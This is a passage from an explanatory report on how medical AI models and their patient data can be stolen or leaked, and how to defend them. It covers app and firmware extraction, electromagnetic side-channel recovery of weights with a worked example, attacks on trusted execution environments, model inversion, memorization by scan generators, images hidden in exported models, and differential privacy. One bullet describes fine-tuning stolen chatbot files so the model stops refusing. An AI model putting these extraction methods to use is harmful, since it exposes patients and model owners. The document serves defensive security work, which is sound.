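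Encryption often failed as well. Sun and colleagues ran protected apps on their own phone and searched its memory for the decrypted models. They succeeded with 18 of only 29 apps, which is 62 percent, although they report 66 percent. Developers often buy models from the same suppliers, so the 18 extracted models affected 347 apps. An attack on someone else's app may therefore expose a health company that buys a ready-made component.

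In *DeMistify*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2024) tested whether a thief could use the models. Their software finds the model in an app, identifies the code that prepares inputs and runs the model, and then runs that code directly. This avoids the preprocessing problem and, according to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), also helps to get past licence checks. The software successfully reused models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83 percent), though this doesn't show that the parameters were readable in every case.

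These were general apps, used for tasks such as recognising faces and reading bank cards, so neither percentage is an estimate for health apps. There is little direct evidence on health apps. THEMIS altered the models in 327 of 403 Google Play apps, including medical apps for tasks such as recognising skin cancer. It has to extract a model before changing it, so at least some medical models on phones can be extracted.

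*Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems and devices and found unencrypted parameters in 368 of them. One test device had 320 model files, eight of them for health. The study also converted 155 compiled models from Apple's undocumented format into one that standard software can load.

A health company can learn more from testing its own app than from any of these averages. The tester should download the app as a customer would, look for readable models and keys, and then check whether the model appears unencrypted in memory while the app is running.

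### Reading the software in an insulin pump

In *Hacking for Fun and Glucose*, Bellon, Snoeren and Stefan tried to extract the firmware (built-in software) from Tandem Diabetes Care's t:slim X2 insulin pump. When paired with a glucose sensor, the pump can predict a patient's blood sugar and adjust the insulin automatically.

The researchers first intercepted a software update on its way to the pump and obtained eight files, but Tandem had encrypted them and the researchers could not decrypt them. They then opened the pump and found a flat cable with tape over its contacts, apparently left over from development. The cable still worked, and they used it to read the firmware from the main processor and the Bluetooth chip. They could not read a third processor or a separate memory chip, which they thought might hold the encryption keys.

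The manufacturer had therefore protected the updates but left firmware readable on the circuit board. The project was unfinished, and the researchers don't report finding a trained model, but a small one would easily fit in the memory they read. A logistic risk score with 50 features has 51 parameters, which need 204 bytes at four bytes each, and the main processor stores a megabyte.

Reading the firmware meant taking a pump apart, which makes it hard to tamper with a patient's pump in secret. This is a small obstacle for a competitor, who needs to buy only one pump if every pump of that model has the same firmware.

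### Recovering a model from physical signals

A chip gives off a weak electromagnetic field that changes with the numbers it is processing. An attacker can measure this field with a probe, even if the manufacturer has encrypted the storage and locked every port. Researchers have recovered model architectures and weights from these measurements, but with different methods and on different chips.

The attacker recovers a weight by comparing the measurements with what each possible weight would produce. Suppose a chip multiplies known inputs by a secret weight, and the measured signal gets stronger with the number of ones in the result's binary form. The attacker knows the weight is 1, 3 or 5. If the input is 5 and the weight is 3, the result is 15, or 1111 in binary, which has four ones.

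| Input | Ones if the weight is 1 | Ones if the weight is 3 | Ones if the weight is 5 | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 8.8 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7.1 |
| Correlation with the signal | 0.43 | 0.997 | −0.07 | |

The weight is almost certainly 3. A real layer adds up many such products one after another. Once the attacker knows the first weight, the running total after the second product depends on only one unknown weight, so they can recover the layer's weights in order.

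Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, used this method on two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the Jetson Orin Nano. Each weight on the Nano had about 35,000 possible values instead of three, and the signals were so noisy that some weights took up to 20 million measurements. They recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of a network on the Nano, and 316 from the first layer on the Orin Nano. The architecture was a real one, EfficientNet-B0, but its parameters were random rather than trained.

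Recording the Nano's signals took 10 days, and aligning them took another day or two. After that, extracting each weight took about six minutes. At that rate, a million weights would take over 11 years on one computer, or about four days on 1,000 computers. Horvath and colleagues say that they lacked the resources to extract the whole model, but that a well-funded company or government would have them.

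Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *TPUXtract*, recovered only a model's architecture from Google's Edge TPU, a chip for running models on small devices. They recorded the chip's signal while it ran the model, then compared the part for the first layer with signals from thousands of possible layers. After finding the best match, they moved on to the next layer. Each layer took about three hours, so a network with 63 layers would take about eight days.

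Across 18 published models, the researchers correctly identified an average of 99.91 percent of the layer settings, such as each layer's type and size. NC State's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, misleadingly describes this as recreating a stolen model with 99.91 percent accuracy. The copy would lack trained weights, so it couldn't diagnose anything until the attacker trained it, perhaps on the target model's answers.

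| | TPUXtract | BarraCUDA |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered | Layer settings | Some weights and biases |
| Not recovered | Any weights | Most of the network |
| Needed in advance | Knowledge of the chip's software | The architecture |
| Physical access | Fan and heat sink removed, probe on the chip | Device opened, probe near the chip |
| Equipment | Motorised probe, oscilloscope, a chip of the same type for comparison | Probe, identical device, graphics card for the analysis |

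Many medical classifiers use a published architecture, such as DenseNet121, so an attacker could often guess what TPUXtract recovers. Theft of the weights would be a greater loss, but there is still only weak evidence that an attacker can extract a complete set from a GPU.

The attack may be more practical against a language model that a hospital has adapted from a public one. *Kraken* (2026) points out that developers often use LoRA, which trains a small number of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights (16.8 million), LoRA might add 131,072, less than 1 percent. The attacker needs to extract only the added weights, because the original ones can be downloaded. *Kraken* also reports weight-related signals from a desktop graphics card in the "far field", without a probe right next to the chip, but only as a proof of concept.

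Researchers disagree about how serious this threat is. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) argues that a closely related method, extracting weights by measuring a chip's power consumption, is harder than people think. Its experiments used simulated measurements of a small trained image classifier.

Physical signals can also reveal the data a device is processing. *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, presents an attack that recovers inputs from the Edge TPU, and notes that such devices may process medical images. Shielding the chip or performing the multiplications in a random order makes all these attacks harder, though random ordering slows the model down. When Horvath and colleagues reported their attack, Nvidia advised preventing physical access.

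### Hospital servers and cloud storage

An attacker who gets into a server can copy the model directly. DenseNet121 has about 8 million parameters, so at four bytes each the file is about 32 megabytes. An alarm for unusually large downloads would miss a file that small, though it might catch someone copying the 595-gigabyte language model at Hokkaido University Hospital.

The copy in use may also be better protected than the others:

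- **Insiders.** Administrators, engineers and vendors' staff may be able to copy the file as part of their normal work. Few of them need to. An engineer who maintains the web page, for example, can do so without any access to the parameters.
- **Backups.** These can keep a model for years after the company has deleted the original, often with different rules about who can read it.
- **Container images.** A container image packages a program with everything it needs to run. Developers build it in layers, and deleting a file in a later layer only hides it. Anyone who can download the image can recover the file from the earlier layer.
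- **Code repositories.** A repository keeps old versions of every file. If a developer uploads a key or a model and then deletes it, it remains in the history. The company has to revoke the key as well, which LiteLLM's developer failed to do.

There is little public evidence of thieves taking clinical models by these routes, but they are worth checking because copying a file takes far less skill than any attack on the model itself. To look for forgotten copies, the owner can calculate the model file's checksum, a short code derived from its contents, and search the organisation's storage for files with the same checksum. The search won't find copies inside compressed backups or in other formats, so the owner needs to unpack the backups first and ask developers about any converted copies.

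Cloud servers add a risk from other customers. *CloakLM* (2026) explains that a model's weights stay in the graphics processor's memory, in large continuous blocks, for as long as the service runs. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes how an attacker who shares the processor with the victim can read weights from its memory. The researchers used the stolen weights only to identify which public model the victim had started from, and left rebuilding a working copy to future research. A hospital can avoid this attack by not sharing the processor.

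### Encrypting the model file

*All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical thief trying to steal the model from a real health app that diagnoses skin cancer and diabetes. The developer encrypts the file, so the thief looks for the model in memory. When the developer moves the model into protected hardware, the thief turns to physical signals. The developer then disguises those signals, and the thief goes back to sending queries and training a surrogate. Most protections used in practice also block one route and leave another open.

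File encryption works well for model copies that aren't running, such as a backup or a hospital's old disk, because a thief gets nothing useful if the key is stored elsewhere. On a phone, the app needs the key to run the model, so encryption only delays someone who can inspect the app. Sun and colleagues recovered models from memory even when developers had encrypted them several times or had encrypted the code as well.

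A developer can also tie the model to the app. Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe MMGuard, which changes the model so that it needs a key derived from the app's digital signature to give correct answers. The model file therefore doesn't work properly if copied on its own. MMGuard worked for 37 of 43 apps and added an average of 449 milliseconds to the start-up time, which is acceptable for most health apps. But the check runs on the phone, where an attacker can study it or use the genuine app to run the model, as DeMistify does.

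### Obfuscation and THEMIS

Obfuscation rewrites a model so that it is harder to understand but gives the same answers. For example, a developer could multiply all the weights and biases in one ReLU layer by 3 and divide the next layer's weights by 3. The weights in both layers would differ from the originals, but the network's output wouldn't change, so a thief who copied both layers would still have a working model.

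Real systems combine many such changes. One of them, ModelObfuscator, slowed models by only about 1 percent but used about 20 percent more memory. Some of the same researchers later showed that an attacker could defeat it by watching the app run. Their next system, DynaMO, reduced the share of weights that an attack recovered from 98.8 to 52.5 percent.

Some developers compile the model into program code so that the app contains no separate model file, but this isn't reliable either. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* describes REDLC, which uses machine learning to turn compiled models back into editable ones and succeeded with 92.6 percent of 244 models from real apps. Even perfect obfuscation wouldn't stop a thief from sending unlimited queries to the app on their own phone and training a surrogate model on the answers.

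THEMIS watermarks the model in a finished app using secret trigger inputs, but it doesn't stop theft. Huang, Zhang and colleagues designed it for app stores because many developers lack the skills to add watermarks themselves. The store extracts the model, changes some of its weights to add the watermark, and rebuilds the app.

A medical developer should be cautious about allowing this. According to the survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues, THEMIS can reduce accuracy by up to 12.76 percent when the store has no data on the model's labels. Patients would also receive a different version of the model from the one the developer tested. Adding any watermark before clinical testing would be safer. A thief may also be able to disable the watermark by converting the model to another format or changing how the app handles inputs.

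### Secure boot and locked debug ports

With secure boot, a device checks the firmware's digital signature every time it starts and refuses to run an altered version. This stops an attacker from installing firmware that sends out the model. Secure boot doesn't hide the original firmware, because a signature shows who made a file but doesn't encrypt it.

Manufacturers can lock a device's debug ports before selling it to stop people from reading the firmware. Locking the two chips in the insulin pump would have blocked the route that Bellon and colleagues used. The lock has to cover every chip that stores code or parameters. It makes faulty devices harder to repair or investigate, and a well-equipped laboratory may still find a way around it.

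A check at start-up can also miss later changes. Apple's devices verify the system's storage when they start, but Agyemang and colleagues saw no further check when the software loaded a model. They changed 16 bytes in one weight file, which flipped the model's answer for seven of eight test inputs. They did this on a virtual iPhone whose protections they had already disabled, so an ordinary app couldn't do the same. A manufacturer whose model controls treatment should still have the device check the model file every time it loads the model.

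### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a computer that even the operating system isn't supposed to be able to read. The hardware can also produce an attestation, which is signed proof of what software is running inside. The model's owner checks the attestation and only then sends the key that decrypts the model.

On phones, the protected area often has too little memory for a whole model. TZ-LLM, one of the systems in the survey by Huang, Zheng and colleagues, fits a language model into this area by loading its parameters in stages. The first word of each answer then takes 5 to 28 percent longer to appear, which users might barely notice. The bigger obstacle is that no widely used software lets ordinary app developers do this across different phones.

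Other systems scramble the weights and leave most of the calculation to the phone's ordinary processors. This can fail when the model started from a public one, as many medical models do. Training on medical data may change the public weights only slightly, so the private weights can still resemble the public ones even after scrambling. An attack called ArrowMatch uses this resemblance to work out the private weights. ArrowMatch's designers also developed a stronger way to scramble the weights, but it makes the model slower to answer.

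Researchers have repeatedly broken these protections on servers over the past 14 months. TEE.fail, an attack reported in October 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025), uses a device that costs under $1,000 and sits between the server's processor and its memory. By recording the traffic between them, attackers can steal cryptographic keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments. Some of these keys sign attestations, so an attacker can make an unprotected machine look safe, and a model's owner might then send it the decryption key. SecurityWeek reports that the stolen keys can also undermine Nvidia's protection for graphics processors.

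AMD does not plan to fix this, because its SEV-SNP technology isn't designed to withstand physical attacks, according to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small device that drops some updates to a server's memory. The processor keeps using the old data and doesn't detect the missing updates, because the old data still decrypts correctly. On Intel's system, they used the device to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and forge its attestation.

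Other attacks need no extra hardware. XCA's *Mior* (2026) shows that a malicious cloud host can read and change the memory of virtual machines protected by AMD's technology, or forge their attestations. *SKYFALL* describes how privileged software on an AMD machine can recover protected data left in the processor's cache. The Hacker News covered both attacks in November in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026).

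Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that after a user verifies a genuine server, an attacker can divert the connection to a compromised machine. None of the seven methods they tested for tying the attestation to the connection prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

None of these attacks involved a medical model, and updates may fix some of them. Trusted execution is still useful against other cloud customers and intruders with only limited access. But companies often buy it to protect a model from the cloud provider, and Mior and SKYFALL undermine that protection on AMD machines. A model's owner who doesn't trust the provider at all should run the model on their own server.

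For small devices, *Tessera* (2026) proposes keeping the weights encrypted in main memory and decrypting them only inside the AI chip. Someone probing the memory would get only encrypted data. The paper's security analysis covers four types of attack, but not measurement of the chip's electromagnetic field.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In this toy version, a model has weights of 1 and 2, and its owner hides them by multiplying both by a secret number, 7. The user's phone receives 7 and 14. For a patient with features 3 and 4, it calculates 7 × 3 + 14 × 4 = 77. The owner divides by 7 and gets 11, the same result as 1 × 3 + 2 × 4. (This version isn't secure, because anyone can see that one weight is twice the other. Real systems add random noise to hide such patterns.)

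A phone that runs a model with homomorphically encrypted weights can't read the result without help from the model's owner, because the key that decrypts the result would also decrypt the weights. An app protected this way therefore needs an internet connection, and the model's owner might as well run the whole model on a server. Homomorphic encryption is more useful for protecting patient information. A hospital can encrypt a scan, have a company's server analyse it, and decrypt the answer without the company seeing the scan.

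The main drawback of computing on encrypted data is speed. Each encrypted number is much larger than the original, and one multiplication becomes many. Steps such as ReLU, which checks whether a number is positive, need slow workarounds or approximations. The slowdown varies widely, but it can be a factor of thousands. At a slowdown of 1,000 times, a prediction that normally takes 50 milliseconds would take 50 seconds. That might be acceptable for a risk score that a clinic calculates overnight, but not for an emergency scan.

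The software is another obstacle. Nayan and colleagues found that many research defences had no public code or didn't work when they tried to reproduce them. E2DM, the only one they list that computes on encrypted data, had no public code.

### Keeping the model on a server

The most reliable way to protect a phone app's model is to keep it on a server. The app sends a photo to the server and gets back an answer, so users have only black-box access. They can still train a surrogate model, but the owner can limit and monitor their queries.

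Running the model on a server means that patients' images leave the phone, the app stops working without a connection, and the company has to protect a server that receives medical data. A breach of that server could do more harm than the theft of the model. If the model is cheap to replace, and patients need to use it offline or keep their photos private, the company may do better to leave it on the phone and accept the risk of copying.

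A company can also split the product, for example by running a simple model on the phone to check whether a photo is sharp enough and the valuable diagnostic model on the server. If the app must work offline, the company could release a smaller model and keep its best one on the server.

The table matches each type of deployment to suitable protections. The stronger ones are easier to justify when a model's files also contain information about the patients in its training data.

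| Deployment | Easiest route to the files | Protection to use | Main remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app that can use the internet | Downloading the app | Keep the model and all keys on a server | Surrogate training and server breaches |
| Phone app that must work offline | Downloading the app | Release a less valuable model, with encryption and obfuscation to slow copying | Anyone with enough skill can copy the model |
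| Wearable device, such as an insulin pump | Buying one and opening it | Lock the debug ports on every chip, encrypt stored firmware and use secure boot | A well-equipped laboratory |
| Hospital equipment with its own AI chip | Access to the equipment or a second-hand unit | The same, plus control of physical access and secure disposal; shielding for very valuable models | Physical signals |
| Hospital's own server | Administrators, backups and container images | Restrict and log file access, encrypt backups and keep the keys elsewhere | An administrator who can read the running model |
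| Rented cloud server | Stolen logins, leaked keys and code repositories | Restrict access, revoke leaked keys, avoid shared graphics processors and use an updated trusted execution environment | A malicious cloud provider |

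## Recovering patient information from model files

An attacker can copy a model's files from an app or a server, or download them if the developer has published them. The files rarely contain readable patient records, so the attacker usually has to infer patient information from how the model behaves. However, a dishonest insider can hide whole images in a model file.

### What the files add to querying

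Without query limits, an attacker can generate and search a very large number of a model's outputs. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* presents MedVAR, which generates CT and MRI slices. On the researchers' hardware, it produced 50 to 132 images per second, depending on the size of the model. At those speeds, an attacker could generate a million images in two to six hours and search them for copies of real scans. Generating that many through an interface limited to 1,000 images a day would take almost three years.

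The files also let an attacker do three things that most interfaces don't allow:

- **Calculate gradients.** The attacker can adjust an image until the model is almost certain that it shows pneumonia. Thousands of patients may have shaped that category, so the result usually reflects what the model associates with pneumonia in general. It is more revealing when a category contains only one person, as in face recognition. (Gradient inversion is a different attack, which starts from a federated training update.)
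- **Read internal activations.** These are the numbers that each layer produces, including the embedding. They may contain information about a patient that the final score leaves out.
- **Train the model further.** The attacker can train a chatbot to stop refusing certain questions. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, point out that output filters and safety training leave memorized information in the parameters.

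MedVAR's developers compared membership inference using the model itself with membership inference using only its generated images. Using the probabilities that the model gave to each slice, they identified 3.54 percent of training slices at a false positive rate of 1 percent. By looking for close matches among generated images, they identified about 1.1 percent, almost the same as guessing. Both attacks were weak, but publishing the model would have revealed more than publishing its images. The developers attacked only the smallest version of MedVAR, so the larger ones may leak more.

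### Inferring a patient's genes from a dosing model

The best-known example of model inversion in medicine concerns warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, partly because of their genes. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, studied a linear model that predicts the dose from a patient's genes, age, height, weight and other details. They reversed the prediction, inferring a patient's genes from the dose and the rest of the patient's details.

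The attacker knows the patient's actual dose, some background facts, how common each genetic variant is and how large the model's errors usually are. They try each possible variant g in the model and calculate:

score(g) = p(g) × P(actual dose | dose predicted for g)

Here p(g) is the share of people with the variant, and the second term measures how well the actual dose fits the prediction. The attacker chooses the variant with the highest score. If other details are missing too, the attacker tries every combination of their possible values and adds up the scores for each variant.

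In this invented example, the patient takes 22 mg a week and the model's errors have a standard deviation of 10 mg. The gene is VKORC1, and a patient can have one of three combinations of its variants. The fit is 1 when the prediction is exactly right.

| Variant | Share of people | Predicted dose | Fit with 22 mg | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 0.30 | 40 mg | 0.20 | 0.06 | 9% |
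| A/G | 0.36 | 30 mg | 0.73 | 0.26 | 40% |
| A/A | 0.34 | 20 mg | 0.98 | 0.33 | 51% |

Without the model, the attacker would guess A/G, the most common variant. With it, they would guess A/A.

Fredrikson and colleagues trained the model on 2,644 patients. The attack identified the VKORC1 variant with up to 58 percent accuracy, compared with 36 percent for always guessing the most common one. A model trained specifically to predict the variant was only about 5 percentage points more accurate. For a second gene, CYP2C9, the attack was no more accurate than guessing. The attack needs only the model's predictions, but researchers often publish dosing formulas in full, so anyone can compute those predictions without a query limit.

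This result doesn't by itself show that the model leaked a participant's record. A dosing model is useful because it captures how genes affect the dose across the population, and an attacker can use that pattern against patients who never took part in the study. Fredrikson and colleagues checked this with 853 patients held out of training. For VKORC1, the attack was 3 points more accurate on the training patients than on the held-out patients, and a small gap remained when they divided the patients in other ways.

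Most of the 22-point gain over guessing therefore came from the population pattern rather than from anything specific to participants. The distinction may not matter to a patient whose genes an attacker infers, but it means that keeping the patient's dose private would help, while leaving them out of the training data would barely make a difference.

### A name that appears in one training image

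Hartley and colleagues tested for a leak that a population pattern can't explain. They printed the invented name "JOHN" in the corner of one CheXpert training image, trained the classifier, and then added the name to other images to see whether the scores changed. Their memorization score is:

M = average of [P(y | image with the name) − P(y | same image without it)]

Here y is the diagnosis attached to the original named image. If the name raises the average probability of that diagnosis from 0.50 to 0.60, M is 0.10. A tester who doesn't know the diagnosis can calculate M for each possible one and take the highest. For a real patient, this could reveal both the diagnosis and that their image was in the training data.

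The name significantly raised the score in six of ten training runs, but the average M was only 0.007 (0.7 percentage points). This is weak evidence of memorization. Any unfamiliar mark might shift a model's scores slightly up or down, and with enough test images even a tiny shift is statistically significant. Since the test counts only increases, a meaningless mark could pass it in about half of the runs. A tester should therefore repeat the test with names that weren't in the training data, and with models that never trained on the name.

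The evidence is stronger for simpler data. On an artificial dataset with three numbers per record, one unusual value produced an average M of 0.51. The effect was strongest when every other record had a zero in the same position, with 83 percent of the networks memorizing the value, compared with 41 percent when the other records had varied values there. If the same is true of X-rays, a name-removal step that misses one image could make that name easier to memorize than if every image had a name.

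Common techniques for reducing overfitting did not prevent memorization in tests on small pictures of digits and clothing. Hartley and colleagues recommend detecting and removing printed names from images before training. They also suggest a filter that rejects images containing names when the model is in use, but an attacker who has the model files could bypass it.

An attacker can use the test to check a name they already suspect, but not to recover an unknown name from the parameters. Trying thousands of names would produce many false matches.

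### Image generators that reproduce patients' scans

Image generators can leak much more than classifiers because they output scans. Hospitals and researchers hope to share generated scans in place of real ones, but this protects patients only if the generated scans are not copies of scans in the training data.

Many of these generators are diffusion models. In training, the software adds noise to real scans and the model learns to remove it. To generate a scan, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. If the model trained on only a few scans, the image it produces may be one of them.

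Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues (2024), in *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data*, looked for copies as follows:

1. They trained a separate network to give similar embeddings to a scan and to flipped, rotated or slightly altered versions of it.
2. For each training scan, they found the most similar real scan that the generator had not trained on, and measured the correlation between the two embeddings.
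3. They set a threshold that only 5 percent of these pairs exceeded.
4. For each training scan, they then found the most similar generated scan. If the correlation was above the threshold, they counted the generated scan as a copy and the training scan as memorized.

Each generator produced as many scans as it had trained on. The table shows results for the better of the two designs. The last column is for generators trained with augmentation, which means randomly flipping and rotating the training scans.

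| Scans | Number in training | Training scans memorized | Generated scans that were copies | Memorized with augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart artery CT | 242 | 40.5% | 83.1% | 36.0% |
| Knee MRI | 904 | 48.2% | 87.4% | 27.1% |
| Brain MRI | 1,000 | 30.8% | 51.0% | 6.3% |
| X-ray | 10,000 | 32.6% | 54.5% | 5.6% |

The seven diffusion models trained without augmentation memorized an average of 37.2 percent of their training scans, and an average of 68.7 percent of the scans they generated were copies of training scans. The journal version, *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025), reports the same averages.

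Two experts each reviewed 50 of the detected X-ray copies. Each rejected six. One judged only six to be exact apart from changes such as rotation or contrast, and the other judged only 13 to be. They considered the rest to be copies with small differences, such as missing blood vessels. When Dar and colleagues applied the test to X-rays that the generator had never trained on, it flagged 5.9 percent as memorized. The 5.6 percent found with augmentation may therefore be mostly false alarms.

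More training data lowered the risk for each patient but did not reduce the number of patients affected. When the X-ray collection grew from 5,000 to 20,000 images and the generator made the same number of training passes through it, the share of images memorized fell from about 54 to 18 percent, but the number memorized rose from about 2,700 to 3,500.

Not all image generators copy at high rates. On the X-rays, a generative adversarial network, a different type of generator, made images of reasonable quality with almost no copies. MedVAR, which isn't a diffusion model either, showed no clear sign of copying after training on 438,905 slices.

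A copied scan can identify someone even without a name. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that matched brain scans to the right person with 100 percent accuracy. An attacker would still need another scan of that person, or other information about them, to work out whose scan was copied.

Recent research has focused on better ways to detect copies. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models for Brain MRI* (Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues, 2025) introduces DeepSSIM, a network trained to estimate the structural similarity of two scans even when they don't line up. The paper classes two scans as duplicates if they score at least 0.85, and as similar if they score between 0.6 and 0.85. The memorization rate is the share of training scans with at least one duplicate among the generated scans.

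The 2026 version, DeepSSIM++, beat existing methods by an average of 33 points on a combined measure of missed copies and false alarms, and by 46 points when the scans had been rotated or otherwise altered. These results don't measure how often generators copy training scans. To get enough copies for the 2025 tests, the researchers repeated training scans up to 15 times and put patients' study numbers in the captions.

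A generator can also produce a new image that still shows a recognisable patient, which an audit that checks only for copies could miss. *LCMem* (2025) therefore checks both for copies and for different images of the same person. *CheXGenBench* (2025) uses a network that estimates the probability that two chest X-rays come from the same patient.

De-identifying captions, for example by removing names, can leave traces in the text. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) links these traces to greater memorization by chest X-ray generators. Developers should check captions for them before training.

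### Images hidden in an exported model

Some hospitals let outside researchers train models inside a secure data store. The researchers can't take images out, but they can ask to export the finished model. *Data Stealing Attack on Medical Images* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2022) showed that a dishonest user could compress patients' scans, hide them in the exported file, and reconstruct them outside the store.

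The exported model could still perform its official task of outlining the liver on CT scans, though less accurately than an ordinary model. An 828-megabyte file could hold 100 CT scans at the lower of two quality levels. A new model trained on stolen scans was almost as accurate as one trained on the originals, so a thief would gain most of the dataset's value for that task.

This kind of theft differs from accidental memorization in ways that affect testing:

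| | Accidental memorization | Deliberate hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Ordinary training | A dishonest user, or someone with a stolen login |
| Records at risk | Often rare or repeated ones | Any that the attacker chooses |
| Who can recover them | Anyone with the files and a suitable attack | Someone who knows how the attacker encoded them |
| Would a membership or copy test find it? | Sometimes | Probably not |

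File size is an unreliable warning sign. Li, Ayache and Delingette (2025) cut the largest component from 627 to 29 megabytes in a later version of the attack, described in *Data Exfiltration by Compression Attack*. They recommend that data owners vet users, require multi-factor login, check any model users bring into the store, and review the training code. They also suggest that owners run the last stage of training themselves.

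*Mitigating Data Exfiltration Attacks through Layer-Wise Learning Rate Decay Fine-Tuning* (Thellier, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests a version of that last idea. Before export, the owner briefly retrains the model, changing its early layers a lot and its later ones only a little. The attack tested was Transpose, which trains a classifier to reproduce images when run backwards. On one chest X-ray collection, this defence reduced the similarity (SSIM) between original and recovered images from 0.85 to 0.21. Ordinary retraining reduced it only to 0.61.

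On another collection, MIMIC-CXR, the defence reduced the similarity from 0.71 to 0.13. But the attacked classifier was no better than guessing before the defence (AUC 0.50), so an owner who checked its performance should have refused to export it anyway. The defence also failed to restore a useful MIMIC-CXR classifier after a different attack, which hid compressed images in the parameters.

Thellier and colleagues describe one detection method that runs the model backwards and checks whether it can produce images like those in the training data. The method works only against the Transpose attack and takes manual work.

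In September 2026, Thellier, Li and colleagues showed in *High-Capacity Robust Medical Image Exfiltration via Neural Network Weight Replacement* that recognisable scans can survive this kind of clean-up, including their own 2025 defence. They did not test whether the recovered scans would identify patients. They call for deeper inspection of exported models.

A data owner can go further by retraining the whole model with code it has reviewed and starting values it has chosen. This takes more computing time, but the user no longer supplies the exported file. For the most sensitive data, the owner can keep the model inside the store and let users query it there.

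### Open and controlled release

Openly released models benefit medicine. A hospital with few records can adapt one instead of training its own, and can run it without sending patient data to an outside company, as Hokkaido University Hospital does. Outside researchers can also check a released model for bias, errors and leaks that its developer missed.

The main drawback of releasing model files is that the developer can't undo it. They can delete the download page, but not the copies that people have already made. If a patient withdraws consent, or someone discovers a name in the training data, a corrected version won't replace those copies. Attacks also improve, so a model that passes today's tests may leak patient information under an attack that researchers publish in five years.

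Tonekaboni and colleagues suggest judging a leak by what the attacker must already know and what they learn. In one of their hypothetical cases, a general request to a brain-scan generator returns a near-copy of a real patient's scan. In another, a researcher who already has a patient's tissue image works out that the image was used to train a breast cancer model. The attacker in the first case needs no information about the patient, so that leak calls for broader testing and tighter access, even though the scan has no name on it.

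The law on patient information in models is unsettled. The most common US method of de-identification requires a hospital to remove 18 types of identifier and to know of no way to identify someone from what remains. Tonekaboni and colleagues argue that evidence of a model reproducing patient information could call this into question, but how the rule applies to models is uncertain. In the EU, a model's output can count as personal data even if it doesn't include a name.

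Controlled release is a compromise that can take two forms. The developer can let approved researchers query the model on a server, where it can limit and log their use and withdraw access later. Or the developer can let them download the files after they sign an agreement. Downloading supports more kinds of research, but it gives every recipient white-box access, and the developer can penalise copying under the agreement but can't prevent it.

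Developers who train on restricted records may not be free to release their models openly. EHRMamba2 and Llemr were trained on records from MIMIC, which is de-identified, but its distributor, PhysioNet, gives access only to people who complete research training and sign a data use agreement. In its guidance, PhysioNet also treats models trained on such records as sensitive and tells researchers to share them through PhysioNet under the same agreement. Developers should read each dataset's terms before training, because one restricted source can rule out open release of the whole model.

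## Training a model so that it retains less about each patient

Protection built into training works at every level of access, because it limits what the model's parameters retain about each patient. The model's answers, heat maps and embeddings all depend on those parameters, so they can't reveal more about a training record than the parameters do. Most other defences work against only some attackers. Someone who holds the model's files can bypass an output filter, and encrypting the files doesn't stop an attacker who sends queries.

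Training a model to retain less about each patient doesn't stop anyone from stealing a working copy of the model. It also doesn't protect records that a chatbot looks up while someone is using it, or facts that follow from general medical patterns, such as the genes that researchers inferred from warfarin doses.

### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy compares two training sets that are identical except that one contains an extra record. Private training uses random noise, so the same data can produce many different models. The training process A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of training sets D and D′ and every set S of possible models:

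P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S) + δ

The rule also has to hold with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon), often called the privacy budget, limits how much difference one record can make. If ε and δ are both 0, the record makes no difference. Apart from δ, including the record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely at ε = 1, and almost 3,000 times as likely at ε = 8. δ (delta) is a small allowance for outcomes that exceed this limit, and researchers often set it to about one divided by the number of training records.

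Differential privacy's strict guarantee holds for every possible dataset, even if the attacker already knows every other record (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*). Outside information and further processing of the model can't weaken it (Ziller, Mueller and colleagues, *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*).

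### How private training works

The usual method, DP-SGD, changes ordinary training in four ways:

1. The program picks each batch at random and calculates a separate gradient for each record.
2. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length is above a limit C, the program shrinks it to C.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the total, and divides by the batch size to get the training step. The noise on each parameter has a standard deviation of σ × C, where the developer chooses σ.
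4. A program called a privacy accountant tracks the total privacy loss over all the steps.

In this invented example, the model has two parameters, the batch has two patients, and C and σ are both 1.

| | First parameter | Second parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A's gradient (length 5) | 3 | 4 |
| Patient A's gradient after clipping (length 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
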